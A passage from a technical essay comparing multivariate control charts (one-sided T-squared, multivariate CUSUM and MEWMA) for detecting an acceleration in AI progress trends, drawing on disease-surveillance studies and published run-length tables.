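| all three +1 | 42 | 15 | 14 |
| one +1 | 19 | 32 | 72 |
| one +1, another −1 | 4 | 33 | 200 |
| all three −1 | 42 | practically never | practically never |

The separate charts detect a general rise almost as fast as the weighted sum designed for it and nearly three times as fast as T-squared. Part of their advantage over T-squared comes from the one-sided limits. They detect a change in a single series more slowly than T-squared but much faster than the sum. They are poor only at detecting disagreements between series.

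Separate charts need the variance of each series but none of the correlations, so three series require three estimates instead of six. Because AI baselines are short, having fewer values to estimate may matter more than any difference in the table.

### What disease surveillance found

Public health departments have the same problem on a larger scale. In syndromic surveillance, they track daily counts of symptoms reported at hospitals, looking only for increases, to detect an outbreak before doctors have made diagnoses. Yahav and Shmueli (2012), in *Directionally-Sensitive Multivariate Control Charts in Practice*, observe that these systems ran a separate chart for each series and produced so many false alerts that many users ignored alerts altogether.

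One remedy is to make T-squared one-sided. Dean Follmann's version, which Yahav and Shmueli test, raises an alarm only if the deviations add up to more than zero. This condition rules out half of all false alarms, so the user can set the limit for twice the desired false-alarm rate. For three series, the limit drops from 12.84 to 11.34, and the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation in all three falls from 42 quarters to 25. The sum depends on the units of measurement, so a user would have to standardise the residuals before combining a series measured in index points with one measured in doublings.

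Fricker modified T-squared differently, so that the chart raises an alarm only if T-squared is above its limit and no series is below a floor. He sets the floor low enough that observations seldom fall below it in normal times. Requiring every series to be above its mean would work badly when only one series rises. A second, unchanged series is above its mean only half the time, so the average delay could never be shorter than two readings. Fricker also modified Crosier's multivariate cumulative chart by resetting each series' running total to zero when it becomes negative.

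He compared these charts in simulations with six series, correlations from 0 to 0.9 and an average of 100 readings between false alarms. The modified T-squared chart always detected increases faster than the original. The modified cumulative chart was usually faster than Crosier's original, but slower for small shifts in only a few series when the correlation was high. At a correlation of 0.3, six separate one-sided charts of the latest reading were faster than the modified T-squared chart, however many series had shifted. At the same correlation, the modified joint cumulative chart was faster than separate cumulative charts for small shifts and slightly slower for larger ones.

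As expected from the noncentrality, Fricker's joint cumulative chart detected a shift in one of the six series fastest at a correlation of 0.9, and a shift in all six fastest with no correlation. For a shift of fixed total size, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the noncentrality by 8.4 if one series shifts and divides it by 5.5 if all six do.

Fricker then used real counts of respiratory complaints from five hospitals in one metropolitan area. He took six months as a baseline, during which the correlations between hospitals ranged from 0 to 0.49, and ran the joint cumulative chart and five separate ones over the next two years. The joint chart gave five distinct signals, and a separate chart signalled within a day of four of them. The other, on 25 February 2003, came from the joint chart alone, perhaps because counts at several hospitals had risen slightly at once. It fell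 within the regional peak of a mild flu season. In April, one hospital's separate chart signalled but the joint chart did not. Fricker had no record of the true outbreaks in the city, so he could not say whether the February or April signal was false.

To test detection of a known event, he added artificial outbreaks to the same data, starting on each of the 731 days in turn. Separate charts were slightly faster when one hospital was affected, and the joint chart was slightly faster when three or five were. The differences shrank when the outbreak grew steadily rather than jumping. Steady growth is closer to the AI case, because residuals grow over time when a trend steepens. If the index's growth rose from 14 to 17 points a year, its residual would gain about 0.6 standard deviations every quarter and reach 2.5 after a year. Choosing the wrong design would therefore delay detection less than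 the tables for lasting jumps suggest.

Fricker warns that an increase of one standard deviation may take 10 to 20 readings to detect, even with one false alarm per 100 readings. That delay would be up to three weeks for daily hospital counts and two and a half to five years for quarterly AI data.

Joner, Woodall and colleagues (2008), in *A one‐sided MEWMA chart for health surveillance*, considered counts from several regions. They write that a one-sided cumulative chart is very effective for a single region, but that the most efficient method for several is not readily apparent. They proposed a MEWMA chart in which, as Yahav and Shmueli describe it, the running averages cannot go below zero. They also tested the chart on increases of a different size from the one they had optimised it for, which is sensible when the size of the next change is unknown.

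### Matching the chart to the change

The best way to detect a general acceleration in AI is a one-sided chart of the sum of the standardised residuals, preferably a cumulative chart. Separate one-sided charts work almost as well and do not require a correlation estimate. T-squared is a bad choice for this purpose unless the residuals are only weakly correlated.

To monitor whether developers are getting more from the same compute, the user should fix the chart's direction beforehand and give compute a negative weight. This chart can detect such a change in a few quarters, but it would be slow to detect an acceleration driven by larger training runs.

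T-squared suits changes that break the relation between the series, which may happen when developers train for one kind of test or when a benchmark stops tracking the tasks METR uses. Naam claims that the horizon overstates the length of real research tasks. A joint chart that included a series on real research tasks could show the gap between the two measures widening. T-squared also suits cases where one series leaves its trend while the others stay on theirs, as do Hawkins's adjusted values if the user wants to know which series it was.

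Fricker suggests using joint and separate charts side by side, with an alarm on a separate chart pointing to a local event and an alarm on a joint chart pointing to a wider one. Running both requires wider limits because the charts share one false-alarm allowance. If the weighted sum gets half of that allowance, its limit increases from 2.58 to 2.81, and its delay in detecting a rise shared by the trends increases from 14 quarters to 22, although the separate charts would sometimes raise the alarm first.

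The user has to choose the direction before seeing the data. T-squared equals the largest squared value that any standardised weighted sum of the residuals can reach, so an analyst who looks at the latest quarter, picks the weights that make it look most unusual and applies the limit of 2.58 is in effect running a T-squared chart with a limit of 6.6 instead of 12.84. With three series, that gives a false alarm about every three years instead of every fifty.

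## The multivariate CUSUM chart

Several multivariate CUSUM (MCUSUM) charts from the late 1980s add up evidence from one quarter to the next without fixing a direction in advance. They extend a chart for one series that E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954.

Page's chart keeps the same kind of running total as Healy's, but for the residuals of a single series. If *z*ᵢ is the residual of quarter *i* in standard deviations and *k* is a fixed allowance, the total is

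$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+z_i-k).$$

An alarm follows when the total exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 0.5, a limit of 3.5 gives about one false alarm in 200 quarters. Here are eight invented quarters:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

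The largest residual is 1.6, far below the 2.81 that would raise an alarm on a chart of single quarters, but the running total passes 3.5 in quarter 8. The total was last at zero in quarter 2, so the best guess is that the shift began in quarter 3.

While the mean is unchanged, the allowance lowers the total by *k* per quarter on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. After a lasting rise of δ, the total grows by δ − *k* per quarter on average. The usual choice is *k* = δ/2, halfway between the old mean and the new one. Bourazas notes in university lecture slides on process monitoring that Page's chart has optimality properties for a shift of a given size. To detect falls as well, the user keeps a second total with the signs reversed.

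### Resetting a vector

With several series, the running total becomes a vector, and Page's formula no longer has an obvious meaning. The chart resets a total of −0.2 because it is less than zero, but a total of (1.2, −0.4) is neither more nor less than (0, 0). Hauck (1997), in *Extensions to Regression Adjustment Techniques in Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, describes this as one of two difficulties Ronald Crosier faced in his 1988 paper on multivariate CUSUMs. The other was the allowance, which must also be a vector and so needs a direction.

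Resetting each component separately would avoid both difficulties, but it amounts to running separate charts. Crosier wanted charts that use the correlations and respond equally to shifts in every direction, and so did Joseph Pignatiello and George Runger later, in 1990. Each paper proposed one chart that adds up distances and another that adds up vectors.

All four charts treat the covariance matrix as known and measure a residual vector **x** by its length $\lVert\mathbf x\rVert$, the square root of its T-squared. A lasting shift has length λ, the square root of its noncentrality.

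### Adding up distances

Crosier's first chart, the CUSUM of T, turns each residual vector into its length and puts that number into Page's formula:

$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+\lVert\mathbf x_i\rVert-k).$$

Pignatiello and Runger's version, MC2, uses the squared length instead:

$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+\lVert\mathbf x_i\rVert^2-k).$$

The allowances must be larger than in Page's chart because a distance is never negative. For *p* series, the squared length averages *p* when nothing has changed and *p* + λ² after a shift of length λ. Pignatiello and Runger set *k* at *p* + λ²/2, halfway between the two. For the unsquared version, Bersimis and colleagues report that Crosier's search for the best allowance gave values close to √*p*. Both papers calculated the limits for these charts with a Markov chain, which divides the possible values of the running total into small intervals and works out the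 probability of moving from each interval to every other.

These charts are easy to compute, but they discard the direction of each deviation before adding up the distances. Residuals of (+1.5, +1.5) in one quarter and (−1.5, −1.5) in the next look like ordinary scatter around an unchanged trend, yet their distances add up instead of cancelling. Small shifts are also hard to see in the distances. For two series, the distance averages 1.25 without a change and only 1.33 after a lasting shift of length 0.5, while single distances have a standard deviation of about 0.66.

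### Adding up vectors

Crosier's second chart adds the vectors first and measures the length afterwards. It starts from a running vector **s**₀ = 0 and repeats three steps every quarter:

1. Add the new residual vector to the running vector and measure the length of the sum, $L_i=\lVert\mathbf s_{i-1}+\mathbf x_i\rVert$.
2. If the length is *k* or less, set the running vector to zero. Otherwise shorten the sum by *k* without turning it:

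$$\mathbf s_i=(\mathbf s_{i-1}+\mathbf x_i)\left(1-\frac{k}{L_i}\right).$$

3. Raise an alarm if the length of **s**ᵢ exceeds *h*.

The second step solves both of Crosier's difficulties. The allowance always points from the current total towards zero, so nobody has to choose its direction, and the total resets to zero when it is shorter than the allowance.

Pignatiello and Runger's MC1 adds the plain residual vectors since the last reset and subtracts the allowances only at the end. If *n*ᵢ quarters have gone into the sum, the statistic is

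$$\mathrm{MC1}_i=\max\!\left(0,\;\Bigl\lVert\sum_{l=i-n_i+1}^{i}\mathbf x_l\Bigr\rVert-k\,n_i\right).$$

When it reaches zero, the sum starts afresh with the next quarter.

The two charts give the same values as long as all the vectors point the same way, but differ when the direction changes. For example, two uncorrelated series might have residuals of (2, 0) in one quarter and (0, 2) in the next, with *k* = 0.5. Crosier's chart shortens the first vector to (1.5, 0), adds the second to get (1.5, 2), and subtracts *k* from its length of 2.5 to give 2.0. MC1 takes the length of (2, 2), which is 2.83, and subtracts 2*k* to give 1.83. Each chart therefore needs its own limit, and both papers found the limits for the vector charts by simulation.

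Adding the deviation vectors before measuring the length of their sum helps because scatter partly cancels. Over *n* quarters, a lasting shift contributes *n* times its length, while independent scatter grows only with the square root of *n*. A chart that adds up distances benefits much less because it turns every deviation into a positive number before adding.

### Two series at +1.5

Suppose the index and the horizon have a correlation of 0.7 and both are 1.5 standard deviations above trend in every quarter. Each residual vector then has length √2.65 = 1.63. The table shows Crosier's vector chart with *k* = 0.5.

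| Quarter | Length before shortening | Running vector | Length after shortening | T-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | (1.04, 1.04) | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 2.75 | (2.08, 2.08) | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 3.88 | (3.12, 3.12) | 3.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 5.01 | (4.16, 4.16) | 4.51 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 6.14 | (5.20, 5.20) | 5.64 | 2.65 |

The length grows by 1.13 a quarter and passes 5.5 in the fifth. T-squared never comes near its limit of 10.6.

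The limit of 5.5 is Crosier's *h* of 5.485, rounded. Crosier paired it with *k* = 0.5 to get an average of 200 observations between false alarms when monitoring two series, according to Wu (2006) in *The Performance of Multivariate Quality-Control Charts for Autocorrelated Bivariate Data*. Wu simulated the chart 10,000 times and got an average of 199.59.

Unlike any real series, the stream has no noise, and this affects the comparison. With ordinary scatter around the same shift, some quarters land far enough out for T-squared to signal, and its average delay is about 13 quarters. The vector chart's average delay is a little over five quarters, so the noise-free count is a fair guide to it. The noise-free count is misleading for the CUSUM of T, whose total grows by only 0.21 a quarter without noise. Scatter lengthens the vectors and so speeds up that growth, and an approximate calculation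 puts the chart's average delay at about eight quarters.

### What the comparisons found

Crosier compared his two charts with the ordinary T-squared chart and found that the vector chart had the better average run lengths. Nidsunkid and Chomtee later compared his two charts again in *A Performance Comparison of the Multivariate Cumulative Sum Control Charts*, for two, three and five series, with 10,000 simulated runs per case and allowances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The vector chart was again better at detecting changes in the mean.

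Pignatiello and Runger used Markov chains and simulation to compare MC1 and MC2 with T-squared and with several sets of separate CUSUM charts. According to *The Performance of MCUSUM Control Charts* (Nidsunkid, Borkowski and Budsaba, 2018), MC1 did well across a variety of shifts. For small shifts, MC1 and several of the sets of separate charts performed well against T-squared, which was a good choice for large shifts. MC2 performed about as well as Crosier's CUSUM of T, as expected, since both add up distances.

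Reviewers disagree on whether MC1 is better than Crosier's vector chart. Bersimis and colleagues rank MC1 higher, while Hauck describes the two as similar. A 2013 study by Mahmoud and Maravelakis may be more relevant to AI data than either opinion. According to Nidsunkid and colleagues, the study found that MC1 had better run lengths, both with and without a change, when the user had to estimate the mean and covariance matrix, especially from a small baseline.

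Nidsunkid and colleagues also simulated Crosier's vector chart at several shift sizes, with 50,000 runs for each value. The table gives their delays, in quarters, for two series. The T-squared column gives delays calculated directly for the same shifts. Every chart gives one false alarm about every 200 quarters.

| Length of shift, λ | T-squared | Vector chart, *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.0 | *k* = 1.5 |
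|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 126 | 35.6 | 60.8 | 92.1 |
| 1.01 | 41 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 19.1 |
| 1.58 | 14 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 2.06 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 3.00 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

At a length of about one, the vector chart with *k* = 0.5 is four times as fast as T-squared. At a length of three it is slightly slower, because one or two quarters contain enough evidence for an alarm and the running total delays it. A single residual vector has to be about 6 units long to raise an alarm on the vector chart by itself, compared with 3.26 on the T-squared chart.

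Under the same assumptions as for T-squared, the run length depends on the shift only through λ, so the delays simulated for uncorrelated series also hold for correlated ones.

### Choosing the allowance and the limit

Crosier recommended setting the allowance to half the length of the shift the user wants to detect, the same rule as for one series. The results in the table fit this rule, since 0.5 is the best of the three allowances for a shift of about one, 1.0 for a shift of about two, and 1.5 for a shift of three.

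If both series rise permanently by one standard deviation and their correlation is 0.7, the shift has a length of 1.08, so *k* should be about 0.54. The vector chart then takes about nine quarters to signal. T-squared takes 35, and Healy's chart takes six or seven when aimed in exactly this direction. Nine quarters is a long time, but the shift is small, since one standard deviation of the index residuals is only about one month of growth.

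A user who doesn't know how large the next shift will be does better with a small allowance. Using *k* = 0.5 instead of 1.5 delays detection of a shift of three by less than one quarter, from 1.8 quarters to 2.7. Using *k* = 1.5 instead of 0.5 delays detection of a shift of 0.45 by fourteen years, from 36 quarters to 92. TIBCO's statistics software fixes *k* at 0.5 for its MC1 chart, so users don't have to choose it, according to *Multivariate Quality Control Computational Details*.

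Non-normal residuals also add fewer false alarms when the allowance is small. Nidsunkid and colleagues kept the limits for normal data and simulated a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often. The average time between false alarms fell from 200 quarters to 132 with *k* = 0.5, to 62 with *k* = 1.0 and to 44 with *k* = 1.5. For skewed lognormal data it fell to 143 with *k* = 0.5 and 65 with *k* = 1.0. AI residuals could well have heavy tails, because a single strong release can lie far above trend.

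A new chart can also look better than it is if the chart it is compared with has a badly chosen allowance. The mixed EWMA-CUSUM chart smooths a single series before putting it into a CUSUM. Its inventors compared it with an ordinary CUSUM whose allowance was 0.5. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) repeated the comparison with a better-chosen allowance for the ordinary chart. The mixed chart was then slightly better only for very small shifts that were present when monitoring began. If the shift came after the chart had been running for some time, the ordinary CUSUM was at least as good for every size of shift.

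Once the user has chosen *k*, simulation gives the limit for the desired false-alarm rate. Nidsunkid and colleagues found these limits for an average of 200 observations between false alarms:

| Number of series | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.0 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.49 | 3.01 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 6.88 | 3.77 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 9.38 | 5.20 | 3.36 |

A larger allowance keeps the running vector shorter, so the limit can be lower. Monitoring more series requires a higher limit, because scatter at right angles to the running vector always lengthens it, and each added series provides another perpendicular direction.

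This lengthens the delay caused by adding series that carry little new evidence. Suppose a third series joins the noise-free stream, also at +1.5 and with a correlation of 0.7 to the other two. The length of each vector increases only from 1.63 to 1.68, while the limit rises from 5.49 to 6.88, so the alarm comes in the sixth quarter instead of the fifth. With five such series, it comes in the eighth. Page's chart on the index alone, set to detect only rises, would signal in the fourth.

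### When the trend steepens

The run lengths above assume that the residuals jump to a new level and stay there. If the trend becomes steeper instead, the residuals keep growing and eventually become large enough for T-squared to detect quickly. Suppose the index's growth rises from 14 to 17 points a year, as in the earlier example, so that its residual grows by 0.6 standard deviations a quarter, and the horizon's residual grows at the same pace. Without noise, the vector chart with *k* = 0.5 and T-squared both signal in the fifth quarter.

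The vector chart has a clear advantage when the change is milder. If growth is 15 points a year instead of 14, it signals in the ninth quarter and T-squared in the fifteenth. But the chart cannot distinguish faster growth from an error in the trend line. If the fitted slopes are too low by the same amount, the residuals grow in the same way and the chart signals just as soon, even though AI progress has not changed pace.

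### Reading the alarm

MCUSUM alarms, like those of T-squared, can come from either a slowdown or an acceleration. With the vector charts, the user can tell which from the accumulated vector. In the stream at +1.5, Crosier's running vector at the alarm is (5.2, 5.2), so both series have been above trend by equal amounts. MC2 and the CUSUM of T record only a total distance, so the user has to go back to the residuals to find the direction.

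Hauck objects that the components of Crosier's vector are informative only when a series is outside its own limits. When only the relation between the series has changed, someone could mistake the alarm for a false one. Suppose the index settles at +0.5 and the horizon at −0.5, again with a correlation of 0.7 and no noise. Crosier's chart signals in the seventh quarter, when the running vector is (2.1, −2.1). Page's chart with the same allowance would never signal on either series, because each quarter's deviation only equals the allowance.

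The vector shows opposite signs in two series that normally move together. An analyst who checks the components one at a time would probably dismiss this alarm, as Hauck fears. The Mason–Tracy–Young decomposition can quantify the discrepancy, and would attribute most of the running vector's squared length to the horizon given the index.

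## The multivariate EWMA chart

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also uses past deviations, but gives them less weight as they age, whereas a CUSUM adds them up and subtracts an allowance. S. W. Roberts introduced the chart for a single series in 1959, and *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Lowry, Woodall and colleagues, 1992) extended it to several series.

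### Averaging the vectors

The chart keeps a running average **Z** of the residual vectors. It starts at zero, and every quarter the user mixes in the new vector **x**, measured from its baseline mean:

$$\mathbf Z_t=\lambda\,\mathbf x_t+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf Z_{t-1},\qquad \mathbf Z_0=\mathbf 0 .$$

The weight λ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Because the literature uses λ for this weight, in this section *d* is the length of a shift, the square root of its noncentrality. With λ = 0.1, the latest quarter has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. The latest seven quarters have just over half of the total weight.

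The chart then takes the T-squared of the average, using the covariance matrix of the average instead of that of a single vector:

$$T_t^2=\mathbf Z_t'\,\Sigma_{Z_t}^{-1}\,\mathbf Z_t .$$

An alarm follows when this exceeds a limit *h*. Unlike Crosier's vector chart, the MEWMA needs no rule for shortening or resetting a vector.

To find the covariance matrix of the average, write **Z** as a sum over all the quarters so far:

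$$\mathbf Z_t=\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}(1-\lambda)^j\,\mathbf x_{t-j}.$$

If the quarters are independent and each has the covariance matrix Σ, their variances add up, each multiplied by its squared weight. The squared weights form a geometric series, which gives

$$\Sigma_{Z_t}=\lambda^2\,\frac{1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}}{1-(1-\lambda)^2}\,\Sigma=\frac{\lambda\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}{2-\lambda}\,\Sigma .$$

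The last step uses 1 − (1 − λ)² = λ(2 − λ). As *t* grows, the term in square brackets approaches one, so the factor approaches λ/(2 − λ). For λ = 0.1 this limit is 1/19, so the average eventually varies as little as the plain mean of 19 quarters.

With λ = 1, **Z** is the latest residual vector and the factor is one in every quarter, so the chart is the same as Hotelling's. A smaller λ gives more weight to residuals from earlier quarters.

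Lowry and colleagues also allowed a separate weight for each series. If all the series share one weight, the average delay depends on the shift only through *d*, as it does for the T-squared chart and Crosier's charts.

### Two variance factors, two limits

A user can divide by the exact factor, which changes every quarter, or by its long-run value from the start. The choice visibly changes the results for the stream from the CUSUM section, in which two series with correlation 0.7 are both 1.5 standard deviations above trend every quarter. The table shows the MEWMA with λ = 0.1.

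| Quarter | Each component of **Z** | Statistic, exact factor | Statistic, long-run factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 2.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 5.28 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 7.88 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 10.4 | 5.95 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 12.9 | 8.43 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 15.4 | 11.0 |

The limit for one false alarm in 200 quarters is about 8.65. *Multivariate Control Charts* reprints the value of 8.66 that Lowry and colleagues found by simulation. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (Knoth, 2018) gives 8.63, from a more accurate numerical calculation. Both values assume the long-run factor. With that factor, the statistic passes the limit in the sixth quarter.

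With the exact factor, the statistic passes 8.65 in the fourth quarter, but strictly speaking this chart needs its own limit. Wu used the 1992 paper's limit for the exact factor, 8.79, and got an average of 200.5 quarters between false alarms in 10,000 simulated runs. The alarm still comes in the fourth quarter with this limit. The two limits are close because the factors soon become almost equal, and when false alarms are rare, most quarters in a run come after that point.

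The chart with the exact factor detects the shift two quarters sooner here because the shift was present when monitoring began, but it also has a higher risk of a false alarm at the start. In the first quarter the exact statistic is an ordinary T-squared, and its probability of exceeding 8.79 by chance is 1.2%, compared with 0.5% for Hotelling's chart, whose limit is 10.6. The long-run version has practically no chance of a false alarm in that quarter, since an ordinary T-squared would have to exceed 45.

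The exact factor soon gets close to its long-run value when data arrive every few minutes, as in a factory. With quarterly AI data, it takes two and a half years to reach 88% of that value and five years to reach 98.5%. A user who starts a chart because an acceleration may already have begun therefore has good reason to use the exact factor.

### Comparison with T-squared and the CUSUM

The next table gives the 1992 paper's average delays in quarters, as reprinted in *Multivariate Control Charts*. The MEWMA has λ = 0.1, and all the charts give about one false alarm every 200 quarters.

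| Length of shift, *d* | T-squared, two series | MEWMA, two series | T-squared, three series | MEWMA, three series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 116 | 28.1 | 130 | 31.8 |
| 1.0 | 42.0 | 10.2 | 52.6 | 11.3 |
| 1.5 | 15.8 | 6.1 | 20.5 | 6.7 |
| 2.0 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

For two series, the MEWMA detects a shift of length one about four times as fast as T-squared, but it loses this advantage at a length of 2.5. For the stream at +1.5 with ordinary scatter, the MEWMA takes about five and a half quarters on average to signal, compared with about 13 for T-squared.

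*Multivariate Control Charts* also runs both charts on 25 simulated readings of four series, with a shift of length 1.02 after the tenth reading. The MEWMA signals at reading 17 and T-squared at reading 24. T-squared had an advantage because the software set its limit at 10.73, which produces a false alarm about once in 34 readings. A single simulated run proves little, though. The 1992 delays for a shift of length one in four series are 12 readings for the MEWMA and 61 for T-squared.

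Lowry and colleagues found that the MEWMA performs about as well as the multivariate CUSUM charts. Later figures agree. The next table sets Nidsunkid and colleagues' delays for Crosier's vector chart (*k* = 0.5, two series) beside MEWMA delays interpolated from Knoth's figures:

| Length of shift, *d* | Crosier's vector chart | MEWMA, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 35.6 | about 33 |
| 1.01 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
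| 1.58 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 2.06 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3.00 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The charts differ most at the smallest shift, by less than three quarters in a delay of about eight years. They also agree when a trend steepens. In the previous section's noise-free examples, where index growth rose to 17 or 15 points a year, the MEWMA with the long-run factor signals in the fifth and ninth quarters, as Crosier's chart did. With the exact factor, each alarm comes one quarter earlier if the trend steepened just as monitoring began.

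Wu found that the MEWMA and Crosier's chart performed similarly when they had run for a while before the shift. The MEWMA was faster when it used the exact factor and the shifts were present from the first reading, the conditions that help it most. For three shifts in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, it then took 28.7, 8.9 and 4.6 readings to signal, while Crosier's chart took 33.5, 11.0 and 6.4.

So speed is not a strong reason to prefer either chart. The MEWMA is somewhat easier to explain because its vector is a weighted average of recent residuals in the original units, and the sign of each component shows whether that series has been above or below trend.

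### Choosing the weight

A small λ averages over many quarters, which removes more scatter but makes the average slow to follow a change. If a shift of length *d* lasts, the squared distance of the average from zero, measured against its own scatter, tends towards

$$d^2\,\frac{2-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

For a shift of length 0.5, this value is 4.75 with λ = 0.1 and 0.75 with λ = 0.5. With the larger weight, the chart therefore signals only in a quarter with unusually large scatter, however long the shift lasts. A large shift produces an alarm within a few quarters even with a large λ, and the longer memory of a small λ only delays it.

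Choi, Lee and Hawkins (2002), in *A General Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, simulated three weights for four series, with one false alarm in 300 readings. These are their average delays once the variance factor has settled:

| Length of shift, *d* | λ = 0.06 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 137 | 197 | 249 |
| 0.4 | 53 | 88 | 158 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 22 | 50 |
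| 1.6 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The best weight increases with the size of the shift. As with the CUSUM allowance, a value that is too large can delay detection much more than one that is too small. Using 0.06 instead of 0.5 delays the detection of a shift of 3.2 by less than two readings, but using 0.5 instead of 0.06 delays the detection of a shift of 0.4 by more than a hundred.

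To design a chart, the user fixes the false-alarm rate and the smallest shift that matters. The user then calculates the average delay for a range of weights, each with its own limit, and picks the weight with the shortest delay. Knoth recommends weights between 0.1 and 0.2 for a shift of length one, with smaller weights for smaller shifts and larger weights for larger shifts. The best weight also falls as the number of series grows and as the permitted false-alarm rate falls. For a shift of length one and one false alarm in 500 readings, Knoth's calculation gives a best weight of 0.104 for four series and 0.086 for ten.

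λ = 0.1 is therefore reasonable for the joint rise of length 1.08 used to choose Crosier's allowance. The MEWMA then takes about nine quarters to signal, as Crosier's chart does.

Choi and colleagues also let the average for each series draw on the latest residuals of the others. They tried this on weekly summaries of one person's blood pressure and heart rate. For a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in all three blood-pressure measures, the estimated delay was 78 weeks, compared with 130 for the ordinary MEWMA. However, this version's performance depends on the direction of the shift. In simulations with λ = 0.06 and a shift of length 1.6, it took 7.0 readings to detect an equal rise in four series, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary MEWMA, but 18.7 compared with 8.1 when two series rose and two fell. A general acceleration in AI would produce a joint rise, for which the gain in the simulations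 was modest.

### Inertia

The memory that helps the MEWMA detect small shifts can also delay an alarm, an effect statisticians call inertia. If the average has drifted below zero when an acceleration begins, the new residuals first have to cancel the old ones.

Suppose the index and the horizon spend nine quarters one standard deviation below trend. With λ = 0.1, both components of the average fall to −0.61 and the statistic with the long-run factor reaches 8.4, just short of an alarm. Then progress accelerates, and both residuals jump to +1.5 and stay there. Over the next three quarters the statistic falls to 3.6, 1.0 and 0.04, so it is lowest three quarters into the acceleration. The alarm comes in the ninth quarter of the acceleration, but it would have come in the sixth if the average had started at zero.

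T-squared is better at detecting a sudden large rise. If both residuals jump to +4 after the same nine weak quarters, T-squared is 18.8 and raises an alarm at once. The MEWMA statistic drops from 8.4 to 0.5 in that quarter and does not pass its limit until the third quarter of the jump. If the jump lasted only one quarter, the MEWMA would miss it.

Lowry and colleagues therefore advise always running Hotelling's chart alongside a MEWMA or multivariate CUSUM. Crosier's running vector can also be on the opposite side of zero from a shift when the shift begins. The one-sided charts of Page and Healy avoid this problem because their totals never fall below zero.

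Setting each of the two charts to give one false alarm in 400 quarters keeps their joint rate at about one in 200 or lower. For two series, this raises the T-squared limit from 10.6 to 12.0 and the MEWMA limit from about 8.6 to about 10.2, a figure interpolated between the values that Choi and colleagues give for one false alarm in 300 and in 500 readings. The higher limits cause little delay in these examples. After the jump to +4, T-squared still signals at once, and the MEWMA signals in the fourth quarter instead of the third. After the jump to +1.5, the MEWMA still signals in the ninth quarter.

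### Where the average stands when the change comes

Because of inertia, the average delay depends on the position of **Z** when the change begins. Knoth calculated it under three assumptions:

- The zero-state ARL assumes that **Z** is exactly zero, as it is on a new chart.
- The steady-state ARL assumes that the chart has already run for a long time without an alarm. It averages the delay over all the positions that **Z** could then have, giving more weight to the more likely ones.
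- The worst-case ARL assumes the least favourable position inside the limit. This is close to the limit, in the direction opposite to the shift.

The steady-state delay applies to someone who starts watching a chart that has been running for years. The next table compares it with the zero-state delay, using λ = 0.1, the long-run factor, and limits that give a zero-state ARL of about 200 when nothing has changed.

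| Length of shift, *d* | Two series, zero-state | Two series, steady-state | Ten series, zero-state | Ten series, steady-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.5 | 193.1 | 200.8 | 190.4 |
| 0.5 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| 1.0 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The steady-state delays are slightly shorter than the zero-state delays. After a long run the average has usually moved away from zero, and being nearer the limit when the shift begins speeds up the alarm more than being in an unfavourable position slows it down. The difference is less than half a quarter for a shift of length one in two series, so either figure is usable. *Multivariate Control Charts* calls its reprinted 1992 delays steady-state values, but they match Knoth's zero-state figures.

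The worst-case delay matters more. For a shift of length one, the shortest that any λ can achieve is 12.7 readings with two series and 14.2 with three. Hotelling's chart takes 41.9 and 52.4 readings, and its delay is the same in all three cases because it has no memory. For a shift of this size, the MEWMA is more than three times as fast even in its worst case, so inertia is a weak reason to prefer T-squared.

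The weight that minimises the worst-case delay is much larger than the one that minimises the other two delays, because a larger weight reduces the influence of misleading past data sooner. Prabhu and Runger's *Designing a Multivariate EWMA Control Chart* (1997) considers all three cases in its recommendations. The worst case is also rare, and according to Knoth it becomes less likely as the number of series grows.

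The rarity of the worst case is less reassuring for AI trends than for a factory. Knoth's probabilities assume that nothing had changed before the shift, so that **Z** moved away from zero only by chance. If the fitted trend line is too steep, every residual is too low and the average stays too low. An acceleration would then begin near the worst case far more often than those probabilities would give.

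### How users set the limit now

The published limits assume independent, normally distributed vectors with a known covariance matrix. Two recent applications use the 1992 statistic with limits derived from their own data.

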